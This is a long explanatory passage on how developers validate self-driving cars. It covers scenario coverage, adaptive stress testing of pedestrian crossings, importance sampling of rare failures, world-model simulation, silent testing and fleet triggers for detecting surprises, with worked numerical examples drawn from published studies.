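*p* is the share of real traffic that belongs to a given scenario type, and *q* is the probability that the car fails in a scenario of that type. A coverage measure records whether the developer has tested each type, but does not include *p* or *q*.

Suppose a developer has 100 scenario types, runs 30 tests of each, and sees no failures. Coverage is 100%, but a car that fails in one out of ten scenarios of some type would still pass all 30 tests of that type about 4% of the time. That weakness hardly matters if the type makes up one in a million of the scenarios the car meets, but if it makes up 60% of them, the car fails in at least 6% of all scenarios.

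Choosing difficult scenarios does not always find flaws faster than ordinary driving. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with a single flaw that appears in only one type of scenario, and compare spreading tests equally over all the types with drawing them at random from real traffic. Equal spreading works better if the flawed type is rarer in traffic than in the equally spread tests, and worse if it is more common.

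Suppose, for example, that 10,000 tests are either split equally among 100 scenario types, giving each type 100 tests, or drawn at random from traffic. If the flawed type makes up 0.1% of traffic and the car fails in 1% of its scenarios, equal splitting finds the flaw 63% of the time and random testing only 10% of the time. If the type makes up 20% of traffic and the car fails in 1 in 2,000 of its scenarios, random testing finds the flaw 63% of the time and equal splitting only 5% of the time. The common flaw causes ten times as many failures on the road as the rare one, so missing it leaves more risk.

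Repairs make it harder to interpret a test with no failures. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing. If engineers run the same tests and fix bugs until the car passes, the car is free only of the bugs that those tests can find. A slightly different scene may still make it fail. To learn how safe the repaired car is, engineers need to test it in scenarios they did not use when making the repairs.

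Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer should stop when the remaining risk falls to a level the assessors accept. This requires an estimate of *p* for real traffic, which changes whenever a city builds a road or closes a lane. They offer their simple models only as a starting point for a stopping rule.

Even an agreed rule might require more testing than anyone can do. Amersbach and Winner's *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) converts the distance a conventional road test would need into a number of scenarios. Under its assumptions, that number is about ten times what a developer could feasibly simulate. Amersbach and Winner think other ways of reducing the effort could close the gap, but note that developers still lack representative scenario catalogues and good enough sensor simulations.

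## Searching simulated traffic for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A developer can simulate far more traffic than a test fleet could encounter, and can make dangerous situations as common as it likes. Developers use simulators to find situations in which the machine driver fails and to estimate how often those failures would happen on real roads. A developer can do well at one of these tasks and still learn little about the other.

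### Situations, probabilities and danger

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the same setup to describe both tasks. A traffic situation, *x*, lists everything in a run that the car does not control, such as where each pedestrian starts, how much each one speeds up or slows down at each moment, and how large the sensor errors are. Given *x*, the simulator computes how the machine driver responds and what happens next.

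A distribution, *p*(*x*), gives the probability of each situation *x* in real traffic. Developers estimate it from recorded driving or ask experts for it. They score each simulated run with a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap between the car and any other road user, and count the run as a failure if the gap falls below some limit.

Nobody knows beforehand which situations will end in failure. The methods in the survey treat the machine driver as a black box: they use only its behaviour, not its internal workings. This suits large neural networks, which are too complex for engineers to analyse directly.

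A developer can look for any situation that ends in failure, or for the most likely one. Estimating the probability of failure is harder, because it means adding up the probabilities of all the situations that end in failure. Suppose the most likely way to crash has a one in a million chance per run, and a thousand rarer ways each have a one in ten million chance. The total is about one in 10,000, and the most likely crash accounts for only 1% of it.

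### Searching for a failure

If failures are rare, a program that tries situations at random wastes nearly all its runs on uneventful driving. The measure of danger speeds up the search because it distinguishes near misses from uneventful runs. In simulated annealing, for example, the program makes a small random change to a situation, such as starting a pedestrian half a second later. It keeps the change if the gap between the pedestrian and the car shrinks. If the gap grows, the program usually undoes the change, but it sometimes keeps it to avoid getting stuck on a near miss that no small change can turn into a crash.

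This kind of search needs only one number per run from the simulator, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the length of the run. Path-planning methods save promising partial runs and continue from them, which requires a simulator that can return exactly to an earlier moment. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error what to do at each moment. Corso and colleagues consider it better suited to long runs, though the training can be slow and unreliable.

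Adaptive stress testing often uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. The learning program controls what happens around the car and earns the highest reward for causing a crash through likely events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrates the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and describes a variant that finds failures in one system that don't occur in another. A car developer could use this variant to compare a software update with the version it replaces.

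### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour, with no other traffic. The car ran a simple published driving model that the researchers had adapted to stop for pedestrians. It responded to the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

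At each time step, the agent chose six numbers for each pedestrian. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, forwards and sideways, and the other four added errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Koren and colleagues assumed that on average pedestrians hold their course and the sensors make no error. The further the agent's choice departed from this, the more points it lost:

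points lost per time step = log(1 + *M*)

*M* measures the departure from expected behaviour, roughly in standard deviations. The penalty was zero for behaviour exactly as expected and about 1.4 points for behaviour three standard deviations away. If a run ended without a collision, the agent lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The distance penalty let the agent improve even before it had caused its first collision.

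They compared tree search, which builds a branching record of the choices it has tried, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to make the choices. Both found collisions in all three scenes.

| Scene | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | 800,000 | Pedestrian |
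| One pedestrian, starting 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 800,000 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

The collisions the neural network found were also more likely than those tree search found. The network needed 43% as many simulator steps as tree search in the scene where the pedestrian started 4 metres away, so Koren and colleagues' figure of less than 1% does not hold for every scene.

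That pedestrian exposed a real flaw in the car, because she only had to walk straight on to cause a collision. The car did not respond to her until she was in the road, when it had too little time to avoid her. At a normal walking pace, a pedestrian covers a metre in about 0.7 seconds. In that time, a car at 25 miles per hour travels 8 metres, and it needs about 9 metres to stop even under hard braking. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car look for pedestrians beyond the kerb.

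In an earlier version of adaptive stress testing, the neural network had to be retrained for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) report in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that their later version, designed to avoid this retraining, solved previously intractable crossing problems.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In the other two scenes, the agent caused a crash by making a pedestrian walk into the car's path, and the car was not at fault. Koren and colleagues note that such crashes don't show a designer what to improve.

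The agent returned them because its reward counted any collision as a success and subtracted at least 10,000 points if a run ended without one. In the scene with one pedestrian starting 2 metres away, the neural network lost only 62 points for the odd behaviour that produced the collision. Even absurd behaviour therefore improves the score if it ends in a crash. Improving the car makes the problem worse, because once engineers have fixed every avoidable failure, only unavoidable crashes are left to find.

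Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had behaved improperly beforehand. They took their definition from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules. The rules give a minimum safe distance between road users, and state how each must respond when the distance becomes too short. For a car approaching something stationary in its lane, the safe distance is

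*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* the most it might accelerate before responding, and *b* how hard it must then brake. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because their simulated car had no delay, and *b* to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 25 miles per hour, *d* is then about 9 metres. A response time of half a second would raise it to about 16.

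They drew 1,000 runs from an agent trained with the old reward and 1,000 from one trained with the new. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision under the old reward, but under the new one it had behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

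The agent also tended to find the same crash repeatedly. With two cars and two pedestrians, it mostly returned runs in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. Corso and colleagues therefore tried another reward, which is higher for failures whose paths differ from those already found.

A rule about blame can also remove useful results. Under these rules, a car's behaviour counts as improper only when a collision is already close, so driving too fast past a crowded kerb may not count until it is too late to stop. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, object that ruling out blameless crashes involves subjective judgements of fault and a specification that grows with every exception. A developer might do better to list the blameless crashes separately and check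 whether a careful human driver would have slowed down earlier.

A search may also find no failures. If a developer draws a million situations at random from *p* and the car handles them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than three situations per million. The rule doesn't apply to a guided search, which doesn't choose situations in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. The developer has to know how the search drew its runs to estimate a failure rate from them.

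### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure, *P*, is to draw *N* situations from *p*, simulate them all and count the failures. The expected count is *NP*, and the random error in a count is roughly its square root. The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*NP*), and to keep it down to some level *ε*, the developer needs about

*N* = 1/(*Pε*²)

runs. For a relative error of 10%, this comes to 100/*P*, or enough runs to see about 100 failures.

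If the car fails in one situation per million, the developer needs 100 million runs. At ten seconds of traffic each, that is about 32 years of driving. A thousand computers simulating at the speed of real traffic would take 12 days, and the developer would have to repeat the runs whenever engineers changed the software.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the developer draws situations from a different distribution, *q*, in which dangerous ones are more common than in traffic. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for this:

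estimated probability of failure = (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all runs that end in failure

Suppose that in one of every 100,000 situations in traffic, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the car hits one in ten of these pedestrians. It therefore fails in one situation per million. The developer makes a pedestrian step out in one of every ten simulated runs. In 10,000 runs, about 1,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits 100 of them. Each of these failures is 10,000 times as common in the simulation as in traffic, so its weight is 1/10,000. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives a failure rate of one in a million. The relative error is about 10%. Random simulation would have needed 100 million runs to achieve the same error.

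The ideal *q* would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in traffic. A single run would then give the exact probability of failure. But to construct this *q*, the developer would already have to know that probability, so practical methods only try to approximate the ideal *q*.

The weights can correct only for situations that *q* includes, so *q* must be above zero for every situation that can occur in traffic and in which the car fails. Suppose the car in the example also runs a red light whenever the sun is low behind the signal, which happens in five situations per million, making the true probability of failure six in a million. If *q* leaves out situations with a low sun, the estimate stays at one in a million with a 10% margin of error, and the developer has no sign that it is wrong.

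Including low sun too rarely is hardly better. If it appears in one run per 100 million, a batch of 10,000 runs has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing it. If the batch does contain it, the single failure has a weight of 500, and the estimate jumps to 5%. Averaged over many developers using this method, the estimates would still be correct, but 9,999 out of 10,000 developers would get an answer six times too low.

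Corso and colleagues treat very large weights as a warning that *q* is a poor choice. They mention remedies such as limiting the weights or combining the estimate with one from plain random simulation. But a large weight appears only after the program has drawn the situation that causes it, so a developer who sees none can't conclude that *q* is good. Guided search can help by first finding as many different failures as possible, so the developer can make sure *q* includes them.

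### Learning which traffic to simulate

O'Kelly and colleagues improved *q* step by step with the cross-entropy method. The program simulates a batch of situations and picks out the most dangerous ones, usually 1% to 20% of the batch. It then adjusts *q* to make similar situations more common and simulates another batch. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run.

They tested a complete driving system, including the neural network that interpreted its simulated sensor data, on a simulated stretch of the I-80 motorway. To obtain *p*, they trained models of human drivers on public recordings of American motorway traffic. Their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. At best, this would reduce the 100 million runs in the earlier example to 5 million. They estimated that the method, combined with a simulator that ran faster than real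 time, made testing 10 to 300 times faster per processor than road testing.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses "deep importance sampling" for cases where many uncertain quantities vary at once. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported a much larger gain by training the simulated drivers around the test car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments.

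Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty teaching simulated drivers when to make dangerous manoeuvres, because at most moments of a drive nothing they could do would lead to a crash. These moments add noise to the training and almost no information. Feng and colleagues deleted them from the training data and joined the critical moments together, which is why they call the method dense reinforcement learning. They recorded how much more often the simulated drivers made each dangerous manoeuvre than human drivers do, and used this to weight the results, as in importance sampling.

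Feng and colleagues also tried the method on a real automated car. The car drove on test tracks, one representing a highway and the other city streets, while its software received data about simulated vehicles as if they were on the track. They report that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary traffic.

The possible saving depends on how rare the failure is, so the larger speed-up doesn't mean that the method is thousands of times better than that of O'Kelly and colleagues. If a car fails in one run out of 20, random simulation needs only about 2,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, and no method could reduce that by a factor of 100,000. Both methods reach an answer faster for a given *p*, but neither makes *p* itself more accurate.

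### A risk estimate with its margin of error

In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) of TNO calculated how much an imperfect *p* matters. They built on a method from *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021). The method multiplies how often a type of scenario occurs per hour by the probability that the car crashes in it. It then converts crashes into injuries, but the 2023 case study leaves out that step.

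The data came from 20 drivers who each drove a 50-kilometre route six times, for a total of 63 hours. De Gelder and Op den Camp used the three types of scenario in the table below, describing each scenario by two or three numbers, such as the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. They smoothed the recorded values into a distribution. For each type, they then ran 10,000 random simulations, built *q* from the 200 most dangerous, and ran another 10,000 with importance sampling.

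| Type of scenario | Encounters per hour | Crash probability per encounter | Crashes per hour | Standard error of crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead slows down | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 0.19% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.043 | 0.024 |

A crash every seven hours behind slowing vehicles would be unacceptable in a real product. But the system tested was a simplified adaptive cruise control, which only keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the simulation assumed that no human would step in. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose it because it was easy to understand and reproduce. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the result gives 95% confidence that the system crashes behind slowing vehicles less than about 0.20 times per hour, or once every five hours.

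To estimate the error due to limited recordings, they drew 1,000 new collections at random, with replacement, from the recorded scenarios, so some scenarios appeared several times in a collection and others not at all. Each collection gave a slightly different *p* and crash probability. They didn't have to repeat the simulations, because they could recalculate the weights of the old runs with each new *p*.

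For a slowing vehicle, the estimated crash probability was 0.73%. The limited recordings caused a standard error of 0.15 percentage points in this estimate, while the limited number of simulations caused an error of only 0.013 points. Running more simulations, however many, would therefore have barely reduced the uncertainty.

Most of the simulated crashes came from the extremes of the distribution, where there were few recordings. About 37 hours into the data, the test car, driving at 100 km/h, came up behind a vehicle travelling at 41 km/h. This single encounter produced a small peak in the estimated risk of approaching a slower vehicle. Fewer recordings also required stronger smoothing, which made extreme values look more common and tended to raise the estimated crash probability.

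De Gelder and Op den Camp say that a reliable estimate would need far more than 63 hours of data, and even more for a safer car. Their margin of error covers variation within the three scenario types, but not errors in the simulator or the risk from unlisted types, which they treat as a separate question.

### What the simulator leaves out

All these methods can vary only what somebody chose to include in *x*. In Koren and colleagues' simulator, pedestrians could change speed and direction, and the sensors could mismeasure their positions. Pedestrians could not fall over, push a bicycle or hold up a hand, so the agent could never have found a crash that depended on one of these actions. Estimates of the failure rate omit such crashes too. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between *q* and *p*, but neither distribution includes situations that the simulator cannot produce.

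This limits which unknown hazardous scenarios a developer can find. Simulation is good at finding failures in scenes the developer knows about and in unexpected combinations of things already in the simulator.

In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios to see which parts of a scene each method varied: the course of the road, its signs and markings, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, or the weather. Methods based on recordings or on optimisation concentrated on moving objects. They concluded that the generated scenarios did not meet the requirements of ISO 21448. A developer who varies only how vehicles move cannot discover that its cars drive into construction zones, as Waymo's did on Californian freeways in 2026.

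Things in the simulator may also behave unrealistically. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on finding dangerous scenarios and call a faithful simulator "a challenge on its own". If a simulated crash would not happen on the road, engineers lose some time, but they can often discover the mistake by repeating the scene on a test track. But if the simulated car handles a scene that the real car would not, they have no reason to repeat it. Errors in *p* affect the estimate directly. If other drivers brake hard twice as often in real traffic as in *p*, the estimated risk from hard braking will be half what it should be.

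Recordings of real driving avoid some of these problems because nobody has to model the scene. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested a driving model made by their employer, the chip maker NVIDIA, on 1,996 recorded clips. They altered the camera images in eight ways, using artificial fog, noise or changes in brightness, and compared the model's planned path with the recorded one.

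On average, the model tolerated noise up to a level of 50 before its error grew by more than 15%. It looked safer when approaching stop signals, where it tolerated 70, the highest level tested, than when keeping to its lane, where the limit was 50. But among cases where the interference changed the model's stated reason for its manoeuvre, 11.8% of those at stop signals involved very large errors, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. A developer who looked only at the average error would have missed this difference.

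Priyadershi and Frtunikj caution that they have no data on whether any of these errors would have led to a collision. In a recording, the other road users behave the same way whatever the tested car decides, so if the car brakes late, the vehicle behind cannot respond. To see the consequences of a mistake, a developer needs a simulation in which the rest of the traffic reacts.

### Worlds generated by a neural network

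Some developers have begun to create such simulations with world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to generate what the car's sensors would pick up next, depending on what the car does. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. It generates camera images and matching lidar data. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

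World models make it much easier to add things to a simulation, because engineers don't have to build each object and its behaviour by hand. A network trained on a wide range of videos can also generate things that no test car has recorded. But developers still have to request what they want to test, and they won't request a situation they have never thought of, such as a traffic officer disappearing behind a passing car. Generating scenes at random could produce such situations. If the scenes were as varied as real traffic, though, most would be uneventful, and the search would be as slow as any other random simulation.

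A generated scene also comes without a value for *p*. A developer can generate a thousand tornadoes and learn how the car fails in them, but to estimate how often those failures would happen on the road, it has to know how often a robotaxi would meet a tornado. It can work that out from weather records, but it would have to guess how often a robotaxi would meet a child chasing a balloon between two buses.

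Example scenes show the model's range but do not measure its accuracy. An image that looks real to a person may still differ from a real one in ways that change what the perception software detects. Rare events, which testers care about most, also have the fewest examples in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate most when it generates them.

To test whether the simulation is realistic, a developer could take recorded near misses that the model had not seen in training, have it generate the rest of each one from the first few seconds, and check whether the self-driving system brakes as hard and as early as it did on the road. The developer would also have to check that simulated drivers and pedestrians take risks about as often as real ones. A scene such as an elephant on a city street can't be checked this way, so trust in it would have to come from how well the model reproduces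 more common scenes.

### Ten billion simulated miles

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, does not accept simulated mileage alone as evidence of safety. In 肖's *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (2026), an interview published on 24 October 2026, he was asked about American companies that claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, and he replied that such a claim makes no technical sense. He thinks simulated miles mean something only if the company relates them to real miles and states the weather, the road conditions and the car's configuration.

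His deeper objection is that nobody has a coverage criterion for self-driving cars, meaning a way to show that tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. Without one, he says, there is no scientific basis for claiming that a robotaxi is safe. Conventional software has such criteria; testers can check, for example, that their tests have run every branch of a program. That check would reveal little about a neural network, which performs much the same calculations whatever is in front of the camera.

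Sifakis would build up the evidence from smaller parts. He counts about 15 driving manoeuvres, which engineers would verify one at a time before the harder task of verifying combinations. Fifteen manoeuvres make 225 possible sequences of two and 3,375 of three, without counting variations in traffic or weather. Sifakis has an interest in this approach because he advises Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is planning a robotaxi fleet and has started a research project along these lines. That is a reason to examine his alternative carefully, but it doesn't weaken his criticism of the mileage claims.

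A defender of simulation could answer that safety doesn't require testing every dangerous situation, because a developer can estimate the total probability of failure from a sample. An opinion poll likewise gives a useful estimate from a tiny fraction of voters because the pollsters know how they drew their sample. Corso and colleagues count this as a form of coverage, under which testing may end once the developer can say with high confidence that the probability of failure is below a set limit. O'Kelly and colleagues add that engineers couldn't write a complete definition of correct driving. They ask, for example, whether a car behaves correctly if it runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind.

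Ten billion simulated miles without a death could be very strong evidence of safety if the miles were a fair sample of real traffic and the simulator were accurate. They would put the death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about a thirty-sixth of the human rate. But the total alone does not show whether the sample was fair. A developer could reach the same total by replaying a million recorded miles 10,000 times with small changes. If the developer had been searching for failures, the absence of accidents would even be a bad sign, because a good search produces crashes.

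The comparison with a poll therefore counters Sifakis's demand for complete coverage but supports his demand for the test conditions. A simulation-based estimate doesn't cover situations missing from the simulator, just as a poll doesn't cover voters missing from the register. De Gelder and Op den Camp's calculation is closer to what a company would have to publish, because they state where *p* came from, how many simulations they ran, and how much uncertainty each contributes.

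Companies that sell simulation tools don't necessarily present simulation as sufficient either. NVIDIA's Halos SAFE, a set of tools and procedures for collecting safety evidence, combines simulation with software and hardware tests, road driving and monitoring of cars already in use. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* reports that Halos SAFE is meant to support certification but is not a certification and doesn't guarantee that a car is safe.

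## Finding surprises in supervised road driving

On real roads, a developer can come across things that nobody thought to build into a simulator. Before release, the developer can let its software make mistakes there while a person prevents most of the harm. Either a safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car and takes over when necessary, or a person drives while the software only computes what it would have done.

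### Driving with a safety driver

During a test drive, the developer can record the raw sensor data, the objects the software detected, the path it planned and everything the safety driver did. An unplanned takeover is the clearest sign of a surprise. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 also suggests recording emergency reactions and safe stops in cars already in use. A developer can save the same events during testing.

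In May 2026, a Waymo car began to roll after passing traffic blocked its view of a police officer who had ordered it to stop. If a safety driver had been in the car, they would have remembered the officer and braked. Engineers could then have studied the failure from the recording, even if nobody had imagined the scene beforehand. They could have checked whether the software had failed to recognize the order or had recognized it but not retained it. They could also have replayed the recording through a corrected version and built simulated variants in which a bus hides the officer for longer.

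When the safety driver intervenes, no one learns how the situation would have ended. If the driver brakes two seconds before a possible collision, the software might have braked one second later and avoided it too. Engineers can simulate the rest of the scene without the driver's intervention, but they have to make assumptions about how other road users would have behaved. A fall in takeovers is also hard to interpret, because the software may have improved or the drivers may have come to trust it more.

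If drivers waited longer before taking over, the developer would learn more but people would be in more danger. A safety driver was at the wheel of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The drivers get hurt too. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* cites workplace-safety data, obtained by TechCrunch, on at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. In one case, a Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work.

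### Silent running

A developer can avoid these dangers by disconnecting the software from the steering and brakes. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) describes a virtual car that receives real sensor data while a human or an older automated system drives the real one. The virtual car and the real car's driver make decisions at the same time and independently.

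Here a surprise is a disagreement between the human driver and the software that matters for safety. At the intersection with the police officer, the human would wait while the virtual car moved off. Reviewers still have to decide which was right, since the human may have been speeding or distracted. If the human and the software both overlook the same pedestrian, there is no disagreement to review.

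After a disagreement, the recording soon stops matching what the virtual car would have experienced. If the virtual car brakes at 3 metres per second squared while the human drives on at a steady speed, it would be 6 metres further back after two seconds. Its cameras would have seen the street from a different place, and the driver behind might have braked as well. Wang converts the positions of detected objects to the virtual car's viewpoint and replaces each virtual car with a new one after a limited time.

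*Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the recorded scene as the start of a simulation. The method estimates what the surrounding drivers intended to do and simulates how they would respond to the software's decisions. This also turns the disagreement into a repeatable test, although its result depends on the estimated intentions.

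Several virtual cars can run at once. In field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road, Wang, Storms and colleagues gave virtual cars different starting states and found unsafe scenarios they had not known about, particularly ones in which the software tended to detect objects that weren't there (*Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, 2024). Because they staged the crossings, the experiments don't show how often the method would find something new in ordinary traffic.

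### Choosing which moments to keep

Silent running can take place in customers' cars, which drive much further than a test fleet. Storage, wireless bandwidth and privacy then limit what a developer can collect. A hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars, each producing one gigabyte of sensor data per second for ten hours a day, would produce 3.6 million gigabytes a day.

A car can keep its latest data in a ring buffer, a memory that overwrites its oldest contents, and save a clip only when a trigger fires. The trigger might be a takeover, hard braking or a disagreement with the virtual car. If each car saves one 30-second clip an hour, the fleet keeps less than 1% of its data.

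The trigger's sensitivity determines how much work the reviewers have. Suppose a dangerous surprise occurs once per 1,000 hours of driving. A trigger that fires twice an hour would save about 2,000 clips per surprise, which would take about 33 hours to review at one minute each. A stricter trigger would reduce that time, but the car would overwrite more recordings of real surprises. A developer can therefore use a sensitive trigger in the car and rank the saved clips afterwards with slower, more accurate software.

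Reichenbächer and colleagues propose shrinking the recorded data. Their method divides a drive into actions, such as a lane change, and describes the movement in each with an equation that needs only a few numbers. Software can search these descriptions for a pattern, such as a vehicle that cuts in and then slows down, and automatically convert the scene into a simulation. This works well for dangerous movements, but a description of how vehicles moved would not include a police officer's hand signal.

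### Measuring surprise

A trigger based only on distance would fire too often, because small gaps are common in ordinary traffic. For example, a cyclist may deliberately pass just behind a moving car. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), from Waymo, therefore measures how much another road user's behavior differs from what a prediction model expected.

The model learns from real traffic and gives a probability distribution for each road user's future position. One of their measures, Residual Information, takes a prediction made a moment ago and compares it with the road user's actual position, *x*:

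surprise = log(*p*ₘₐₓ/*p*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability density the model assigned to the road user's actual position, and *p*ₘₐₓ is the density at the most likely position. If the road user is at the most likely position, the surprise is zero. Suppose the model's prediction for a car's position is a bell curve centred on the middle of its lane, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the car is 1.2 metres to one side, or four standard deviations away, the surprise is 4²/2, or 8. If the prediction had been less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, the surprise for the same movement would be only 2.

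The other new measure, Antithesis, compares an older and a newer prediction about the same future moment. It counts only outcomes that were unlikely in the older prediction and are more likely in the newer one. Sudden braking changes a car's predicted position before it has much effect on the actual one, so Antithesis can react earlier. It also tends not to flag a car that changes lanes after signalling for a while, because the model had already predicted that it might.

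In one of the researchers' two road examples, a Waymo car recorded another vehicle suddenly cutting in front of the vehicle to its left. The researchers compared predictions made two seconds apart and looked for a peak in surprise when the vehicle cut in, about five seconds into the recording. Antithesis peaked then and was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, an established measure that counts any change in the prediction.

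Dinparastdjadid and colleagues picked both examples by hand, so the examples do not show how many false alarms the measures would produce over a million hours. The researchers suggest combining surprise with closeness and ignoring irrelevant behaviour, such as a sudden stop on a parallel road. The measures also work only for road users that the car has detected. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the model makes no prediction for that person, so there is no surprise to measure.

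### Looking for the causes of missed vehicles

To find out what the perception software missed, a developer needs a second record of what was around the car. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) compared the vehicles that a lidar system detected with labels marking the vehicles actually present. Adee's Bayesian network of lidar misses then gave the probability of each miss under the known conditions. If the system misses a clearly visible vehicle, the cause may be a triggering condition that the network doesn't include.

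The researchers learned the network's probabilities from 80% of the data and searched the other 20% for improbable outcomes. For each vehicle in that 20%, they calculated what share of the training examples had an outcome at least as improbable. If the share was below 5%, they counted the vehicle's outcome as unusual. Experts then examined the scenes in which more than 5% of the vehicles had unusual outcomes.

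On average, this selected 3.7% of the test scenes. The experts examined a sample of 62 scenes for missed vehicles and suggested a possible new cause in 33. They named traffic density and the vehicles' dimensions in 20 scenes each, and construction in two.

Adee and colleagues then checked some of the suggestions by adding them to the network. The number of unusual scenes fell by about 25% when they added traffic density, so the experts accepted that suggestion. The number rose by 29% when they added whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving, and the experts rejected it. They could not check the effect of cars loaded on trailers because nobody had labelled them.

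Engineers can vary a confirmed condition in simulation or on a track. But the search depends on accurate labels. If the person or program that labelled the recording overlooked the same vehicle as the lidar system, the search will not find the miss. Labelling errors can also create false misses, and the experts suspected such errors in eight scenes.

### Recognising unusual images

Developers can also search unlabelled recordings for images unlike those the software learned from. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an input with a probability close to zero under the training data. Under this definition, a traffic jam is not a corner case for software trained on traffic jams, even though an earlier classification listed it as an anomaly. Fog also stops being a corner case once the developer has trained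 the software on enough foggy images.

Researchers trained a neural network on street scenes without bad weather. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to the lists from the training images. A new image counts as unusual if its list has a low probability under that distribution.

They then measured how often this method would rate a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would be right half the time. The method was right 99.8% of the time for images from Indian roads and 99.9% for images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. When they added artificial fog to the familiar street scenes, it was right only 84.5% of the time. The other two sets of images also came from different places than the training images, which may have made them easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

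Light fog was the hardest to detect, at 68%, compared with 98.5% for the densest fog tested. It also did less harm to the network's labelling of areas such as road and vehicles, which overlapped with the correct areas by about 59% in light fog and 52% in dense fog. A simpler method, which averaged the network's own uncertainty over the whole image, worked badly because averaging hides where in the image the network is uncertain. For the Indian roads, it was right only 9.5% of the time, much worse than guessing.

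A dangerous situation can look familiar in a single image. Once traffic had hidden the police officer from the Waymo car, the intersection looked clear, much as it might have in thousands of training images. Only the preceding seconds showed that the car should wait. Schmidt and colleagues analyse single images and leave sequences to future work.

### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and engineers can use them to estimate how often crashes will happen by applying extreme value theory. They choose a measure of closeness, such as the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other. They count every value below a threshold as a near miss and fit a curve to the distribution of these values. They then extend the curve to zero seconds, where a crash occurs. *Improving Crash Frequency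 Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this method to simulated traffic.

The usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, gives the share of near misses that come at least *y* seconds closer than the threshold:

share = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

*σ* describes how widely the near misses spread, and *ξ* describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rarer. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/*σ*).

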